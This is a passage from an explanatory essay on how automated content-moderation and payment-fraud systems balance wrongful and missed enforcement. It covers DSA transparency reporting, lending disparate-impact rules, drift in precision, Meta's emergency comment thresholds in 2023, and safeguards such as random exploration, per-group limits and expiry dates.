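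Trujillo and colleagues also found that only four of the eight networks reported the measures by language, while three reported them by country and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Companies must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, and the researchers found that these records often don't match the companies' reports. YouTube reported taking nearly 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, but the database contains only about 170,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, yet marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

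The DSA also doesn't require platforms to say in advance what precision they consider acceptable, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. Platforms have to publish their precision, but without a stated target, the public can't hold them to one.

### What lenders have to show

An older American law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused credit applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal, such as a short credit history. The reasons let the applicant notice that a fact is wrong, but they don't reveal the lender's threshold or how it weighs errors.

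The DSA gives users a similar right when a platform restricts their content or account. The platform must state the facts, the rule, whether it used automation and how to challenge the decision. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that many of these statements lacked legal references or information about automation. The American lending rule generally doesn't cover a card payment declined at the till, so a wrongly blocked buyer may get no explanation.

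Lenders have also tested their models for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. If the rule serves a genuine business need, the next question is whether another rule would meet that need with less harm. To look for one, a lender can train many models and, from those that predict default about equally well, choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. The card-fraud simulation described earlier suggests that such a search can succeed.

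The federal government has largely withdrawn its support for such tests. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule, effective 21 July, that removes disparate impact from its regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule reverses a position regulators had held for nearly 50 years, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

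Supporters argue that the old approach went beyond the wording of the Act, as in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). But NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that Congress, courts and regulators had consistently accepted it. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that the courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading.

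Lenders still have reasons to test. The rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict anti-discrimination rules.

Platforms and payment companies could adopt notices of reasons without knowing which groups people belong to, but they would need that knowledge to search for a less discriminatory model. A platform usually knows a user's language, country and account age, but not their race or religion.

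Estimating people's groups from their names or dialects tends to hide part of the gap between the groups' false positive rates. Suppose two groups of equal size have false positive rates of 3% and 1%, and the estimate puts 20% of each group in the wrong one. The measured rates would be 2.6% and 1.4%, so the gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.2. An auditor can avoid this problem with a paired test, which submits the same message in two dialects and checks whether the system treats them differently, so there is no need to estimate any real user's group. However, the test can't measure how often the difference harms real users.

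### Would disclosure help people evade enforcement?

The main argument against publishing how a system works is that spammers and fraudsters would use the information. They could change the facts about an account that raise suspicion, or stay just below the exact cut-off. Even error rates can help them, because a published recall of 52% for one kind of abuse and 90% for another would show where enforcement is weak.

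The risk of disclosure depends on what the company publishes. A spammer learns very little about how to look innocent from a cost ratio or an overall false positive rate. Wikipedia publishes its anti-vandalism bot's limit on wrongful reversals and the share of vandalism the bot catches, and the bot remains useful. Secrecy also provides limited protection. Scrapers, for example, learned to get past Instagram's warning.

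A company could therefore publish its error rates and cost ratio, and show the reward code, training data and exact thresholds only to auditors and regulators. The DSA already allows something similar. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor all relevant data, but can remove sensitive information from the public version of the audit report. Regulators can also demand the data they need for supervision, according to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025).

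So far, auditors have made little use of this access. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that most auditors relied on the platforms' own interpretations of the law and did little testing. In its report on YouTube, Ernst & Young declined to give any assurance about how the platform's algorithms are built or how they work, so its audit can't establish which errors they were built to prefer.

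In the next round of audits, the share of negative opinions on the DSA's basic reporting duties fell from 31% to 22%, according to KPMG, which audits some platforms itself. Auditors still noted that some reports left out accuracy and error rates. But checking that a company has published an error rate is much easier than checking that the rate is right.

The platform also chooses its auditor. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than most, and that X then hired another firm. According to the 2025 audit report (X, 2025), X is responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing the benchmarks. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by appointing the auditor and specifying which samples to review.

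Officials can also withhold more information than the risk of evasion justifies. The European Commission refused a request to release a large social network's 2023 DSA risk assessment. The European Ombudsman (2026) found that the refusal was maladministration, after recommending that the Commission examine the document individually and release as much of it as possible.

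## What makes the balance drift, and what holds it in place?

The balance of errors can drift after an audit, meaning that it changes without anyone deciding to change it. The violations, the offenders and the training labels may all change while the reward stays the same.

### When violations become rarer or more common

Suppose violations on the million-post platform fall from 1% of posts to 0.25%. The model and its cut-off stay the same, so the system still acts on 90% of violations and 1% of innocent posts.

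| | 1% of posts break a rule | 0.25% of posts break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct removals | 9,000 | 2,250 |
| Wrongful removals | 9,900 | 9,975 |
| Precision | 47.6% | 18.4% |
| Wrongful removals per correct one | 1.1 | 4.4 |

When violations become rarer but the cut-off stays the same, the platform wrongly removes posts from about as many authors as before but catches far fewer violations. If the least certain removals originally had a 20% chance of being violations, posts with the same score now have about a 6% chance. The system used to accept four wrongful removals to avoid one miss, and it now accepts about 16. Successful enforcement can itself cause this drift by scaring off spammers, which leaves a cut-off that is too harsh for the remaining users.

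Violations can also become more common, which makes a fixed cut-off more lenient than its designers intended. According to Meta, real-world events raised the share of Instagram views that went to violent and graphic content from 0.09–0.10% in late 2025 to 0.14–0.15% in the second quarter of 2026. But the cause of a rise isn't always clear. When violent content increased on Facebook in early 2025, Meta blamed both increased sharing and its own efforts to make fewer mistakes, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

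The swings can be much larger in payments. At 80% recall, 61% of the dollars that eBay's production model blocked in April 2026 were fraudulent, but only 19% in May. The value of honest purchases blocked for each dollar of fraud stopped rose almost sevenfold, from 63 cents to $4.19. Qu and colleagues, who evaluated each month separately at that recall, attribute the swings to a changing mix of fraud. Rarer fraud alone would explain the rise only if the value of fraud relative to honest purchases had fallen by 85% in a month, so the fraud in May was probably also harder to recognise.

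The two systems that Qu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning did not have a steady lead over the production model either. The table gives the difference in precision at 80% recall, in percentage points:

| | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on approved and blocked payments | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Trained on approved payments only | −1.8 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −5.4 |

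With all four months pooled, the system in the top row led by 8 points, more than in any single month. The pooled test applies the same cut-offs to all four months, so part of that lead may come from the system's scores being more comparable from month to month. A company that resets its cut-offs every month should expect a lead closer to the monthly figures.

### When offenders adapt and old decisions supply the labels

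Evasion raises the share of honest users among those above the cut-off. Suppose a system catches 900 scrapers and 100 honest users who resemble them. If half the scrapers learn to imitate ordinary users and escape detection, precision falls from 90% to 82%, even though the system still catches the same 100 honest users. If the company then lowers the cut-off to catch the imitators, it also catches more honest users.

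Offenders can also move or change their language. Meta (2026) writes in a threat report that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and describes scam operations that reappeared in new countries after enforcement in Southeast Asia. In February 2026 the Oversight Board ruled against Meta in two cases for leaving up posts in which users aimed monkey emojis at Black people. The Board recommended that Meta audit and regularly update its training data, according to CyberWell (2026), a group that works against online antisemitism.

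Updating the data can introduce a different error, because past enforcement determines which labels exist. A payment company doesn't learn whether the buyers it blocked were honest. An insurer, by contrast, can establish fraud only in the claims it investigates. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims its model rates most suspicious. The insurer's model could settle on wrong estimates and keep them, like the lender's model in the earlier example.

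### When the reward counts complaints or omits a cost

Complaints are a convenient measure of wrongful enforcement because they arrive without extra work. Meta's PRO, for example, counts bug reports as a penalty. But people differ in how readily they complain. Suppose a reward subtracts 10 points for each complaint from a wrongly blocked user and 1 point for each missed violation. If 20% of wrongly blocked users in one group complain, the average penalty for a wrongful block in that group is 2 points. If only 2% complain in another group, the average is 0.2 points. A system that can tell the groups apart will learn to block users in the first group when the probability of a violation is above 67%, and users in the second group when it is above 17%.

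A recent case shows how much an effective complaint can achieve, though it involved a court rather than a reward, and few small shops could bring one like it. In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat two presidential candidates equally after one of their campaigns complained of restrictions. Meta told the court that people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*).

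User reports are an equally poor guide to missed violations. On Pinterest, an image-sharing site, they correlate only weakly with how much violating content people see, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Some users don't report violating content because they were looking for it.

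Training can increase an unwanted effect without limit if nobody measures it. PRO's over-enforcement on Instagram's mobile website was one example, and eBay's tests contain another. eBay wants to stop most fraud before a payment reaches the card issuer, but its search for rewards ranked the candidates by precision at a target recall, which doesn't measure how early fraud is stopped. The system trained only on approved payments made 82% of its fraud blocks (by value) at the early checkpoint when the recall target was 85%, but only 12.5% when the target was 90%. Raising the target by those five points would have moved most of the blocking to the late checkpoint, and the precision figure would not have revealed the change.

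### Meta's emergency thresholds in October 2023

A manager may also lower a threshold in an emergency and then leave it there. After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), a *Wall Street Journal* article that drew on internal documents, reports that Meta made its automatic filters stricter, then later made them stricter again only for the Palestinian territories. Meta normally required 80% certainty before hiding such a comment. It lowered this to 40% in the region and then to 25% for Palestinians, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which relays the *Journal*'s report.

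Meta has confirmed that it lowered the thresholds, but the exact figures for comments rest on the *Journal*'s reporting. A Meta spokesperson told the *Journal* that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere. Meta also told the Oversight Board that it had lowered the thresholds of another classifier, which removes violent and graphic content, for posts from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision gives no percentages.

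The interpretation of these figures depends on how common violations had become. The last column below assumes that violating comments became five times as common relative to innocent ones, and that the classifier's scores were accurate before the surge.

| Cut-off | Wrongly hidden comments accepted per miss avoided, in normal times | Real probability of a violation at the cut-off during the surge |
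|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 95% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 77% |
| 25% | 3 | 63% |

In normal times, lowering the cut-off from 80% to 25% would raise the system's tolerance for hiding innocent comments twelvefold. But during a fivefold surge in violating comments, a cut-off of 40% would have kept almost the same standard of proof as before. A cut-off of 25% would have kept that standard only where violating comments had become twelve times as common. Meta's explanation is consistent with such an adjustment, but it doesn't establish that 25% was the right figure.

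Errors in the scores make lower thresholds riskier. An earlier audit for Meta found that its Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, according to The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023). Meta also acknowledged internally that it had not been using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of alleged censorship during this period but notes that they may not be representative, so they can't be used to estimate how many wrongful actions the lower thresholds caused.

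Even a justified reduction is right only while the surge lasts. As comments return to normal, a 25% score again means a 25% chance of a violation. Meta described its changes to the violent-content classifier as temporary, but by 11 December, more than two months after the attack, it had not restored the earlier thresholds. The Board made no recommendations in its decision, and Meta said there would be no further updates on the case, according to PBS.

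Meta did withhold strikes when its systems automatically removed copies of videos that staff had already judged to be violations, so those removals did not count towards a ban. The Board considered this helpful but insufficient. The case concerned a video of dead and injured people near a Gaza hospital, which Meta later accepted it should not have removed. An appeal can't correct the classifiers' mistakes if it relies on the same classifiers as the removal. In this case, Meta's system automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers rated the video as very likely to break the rules.

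### What should stay fixed?

A company has to choose whether to fix the weight its system gives to each wrongful enforcement or the number of people wrongly penalized. Whichever it fixes, the other can change unnoticed as conditions change.

The earlier example of a scraping attack showed both effects. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) similarly notes that if precision stays stable while enforcement increases, the number of wrongful removals rises. Automatic controllers like PRO's routinely change the price. A recall target like eBay's holds neither the number nor the price constant.

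When the mix of cases changes, a system cannot hold both wrongful and missed enforcement constant. The practical solution is to fix one and report the other, so that a large change in the reported one leads to a decision.

### Old test cases and fresh samples

Testing on both a fixed set of cases and a fresh random sample helps a company identify the source of drift. If results on the fixed set get worse, the model or its settings have changed. If only results on the fresh sample get worse, the cases have changed. A company that tests only on the fixed set could miss new forms of abuse indefinitely.

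Pinterest combines the two to measure missed violations. Each day it draws a random sample of what users saw, and a language model labels each item. The sampling favours popular and suspicious items, which raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6–11, and the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. People recheck a random subset of the labels, and the company periodically tests the model on a set that experts labelled. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, severely degrading the risk scores used for sampling made the estimates less precise but introduced almost no bias.

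The labels can drift as well. If the labelling model recognises a share r of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of innocent items, then

measured share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share).

Suppose 0.1% of views go to violations, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. The measured share is then 0.19%, almost double the true share. If an update to the labelling model raises f to 0.2%, the measured share rises to 0.29% even though the true share hasn't changed. In late 2025, measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views, which Meta attributed to better reviewer training that changed how people labelled the samples. Labelling the same sample before and after such a change would separate its effect from a real increase.

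This safeguard has become affordable. Pinterest collects 10,000–100,000 labels a day for each of three policy areas, and using a language model cut the cost per label by about 95%. But a labelling model that resembles the enforcement model may misread the same posts. By June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, Wallace reports, citing the *Financial Times*. Meta said the models made 13% fewer errors than its reviewers. Some human checks are still necessary to catch mistakes the labelling and enforcement models share. A platform also needs a separate sample of removed posts, since Pinterest's method measures only missed violations.

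### Letting a random share through

The most direct safeguard for payments is to approve at random a few that the system would otherwise block, as lenders can with applicants they would otherwise refuse. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls such a control group a simple form of exploration.

Manapat's slides, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, describe how the payment company Stripe used this method. In their example, the system approves 5% of the payments it would normally block. If 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent, each represents 20 fraudulent payments, so the system would have blocked about 80,000 without the experiment. The approved payments also provide training labels that past blocking has not distorted.

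The experiment lets through 4,000 frauds. Approving only 1% would reduce that to about 800 but raise the margin of error from about 3% to 7%. A company can reduce losses further by favouring payments with a low expected loss or an uncertain score, though it then learns less about large payments that look clearly fraudulent. It should also refund any customer who loses money because of the experiment.

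Randomness also helped in the insurance simulations. When the insurer chose claims to investigate at random, with chances proportional to their predicted probability of fraud, the model appeared to reach the correct estimates. Under this rule, the insurer is three times as likely to investigate a claim with a 30% predicted probability as one with 10%. Revelas and colleagues only conjecture the general conditions under which this works. The insurer also catches less fraud in the short run because it uses some investigations on unlikely cases.

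Posts rarely justify the same experiment, because reviewers can recheck a removed threat without exposing its target.

### Limits per group and alarms on both errors

A separate limit on wrongful actions for each group keeps a small group's losses from being hidden in the total. The best evidence that this can work comes from PRO. Activity on Instagram's mobile website rose sharply after Meta counted it separately, though there was no control group.

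Small groups are hard to monitor. With 50,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect a 6% week-to-week change in prevalence. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so for a group that makes up 1% of the sample, the smallest detectable change would be about 60%. Sampling small groups more heavily solves this but costs more. A limit can also let abuse through. If a classifier misreads one language, the platform can meet the limit only by raising the cut-off for posts in that language, and the victims of the additional abuse will often be speakers of that language too.

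Pinterest alerts a staff member when a weekly average moves by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect. If daily errors are independent, an alarm at that level goes off by chance about once in 200 checks, but it misses a real change of exactly that size half the time. A more sensitive alarm would catch more real changes but waste more staff time on false alarms. Before treating a sudden rise as real, Pinterest labels the same items again and sends the most influential ones to experts.

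An alarm that tracks only missed violations can fail to detect a rise in wrongful removals. In late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals, while the prevalence of violations stayed about the same in most areas. A weekly alarm can also be too slow. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of action. Suspensions that involve prominent accounts or time-critical events need a quick human check first, though this gives abusive accounts a little more time to do harm.

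### Expiry dates and approval of new rewards

An emergency threshold should have a recorded reason, a named person responsible and an expiry date. On that date, the old threshold returns unless that person renews the change based on a fresh sample. This would have forced Meta to decide before December whether to keep its October 2023 thresholds. The Board had a similar concern about another temporary measure from the same period, an exception that allowed some images of victims. It could not tell whether the exception was part of Meta's crisis protocol or improvised, according to JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* (2023).

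The argument for expiry dates is based on episodes like this one, not on a trial. The main danger of an expiry date is that the threshold returns to normal too early. In the fivefold surge above, going back to a cut-off of 80% would hide only comments whose actual chance of breaking a rule was at least 95%, and many threats would stay up. Short renewal periods, with new data each time, reduce that danger but add work during a crisis.

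Changes to the reward need approval for the same reason. At Pinterest, experts must approve any change to the labelling model's instructions, and the new version must pass a test on the reference set. Dobi and colleagues accept the extra work because it prevents unnoticed shifts in the measurements. For an enforcement system, the reviewer should see both the penalties and the errors that the new reward produces on recent cases, broken down by group.

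Nobody can usefully approve every daily adjustment by a controller, but a company could approve a range for each weight and require a decision when the controller reaches either limit. At the lower limit, the system would leave part of its budget unused and let through abuse it could have stopped, while at the upper limit it might exceed the budget until someone responded. The models should still be able to update their predictions without approval. If those updates had needed approval, PRO could not have dropped Instagram's faulty identity check so quickly.
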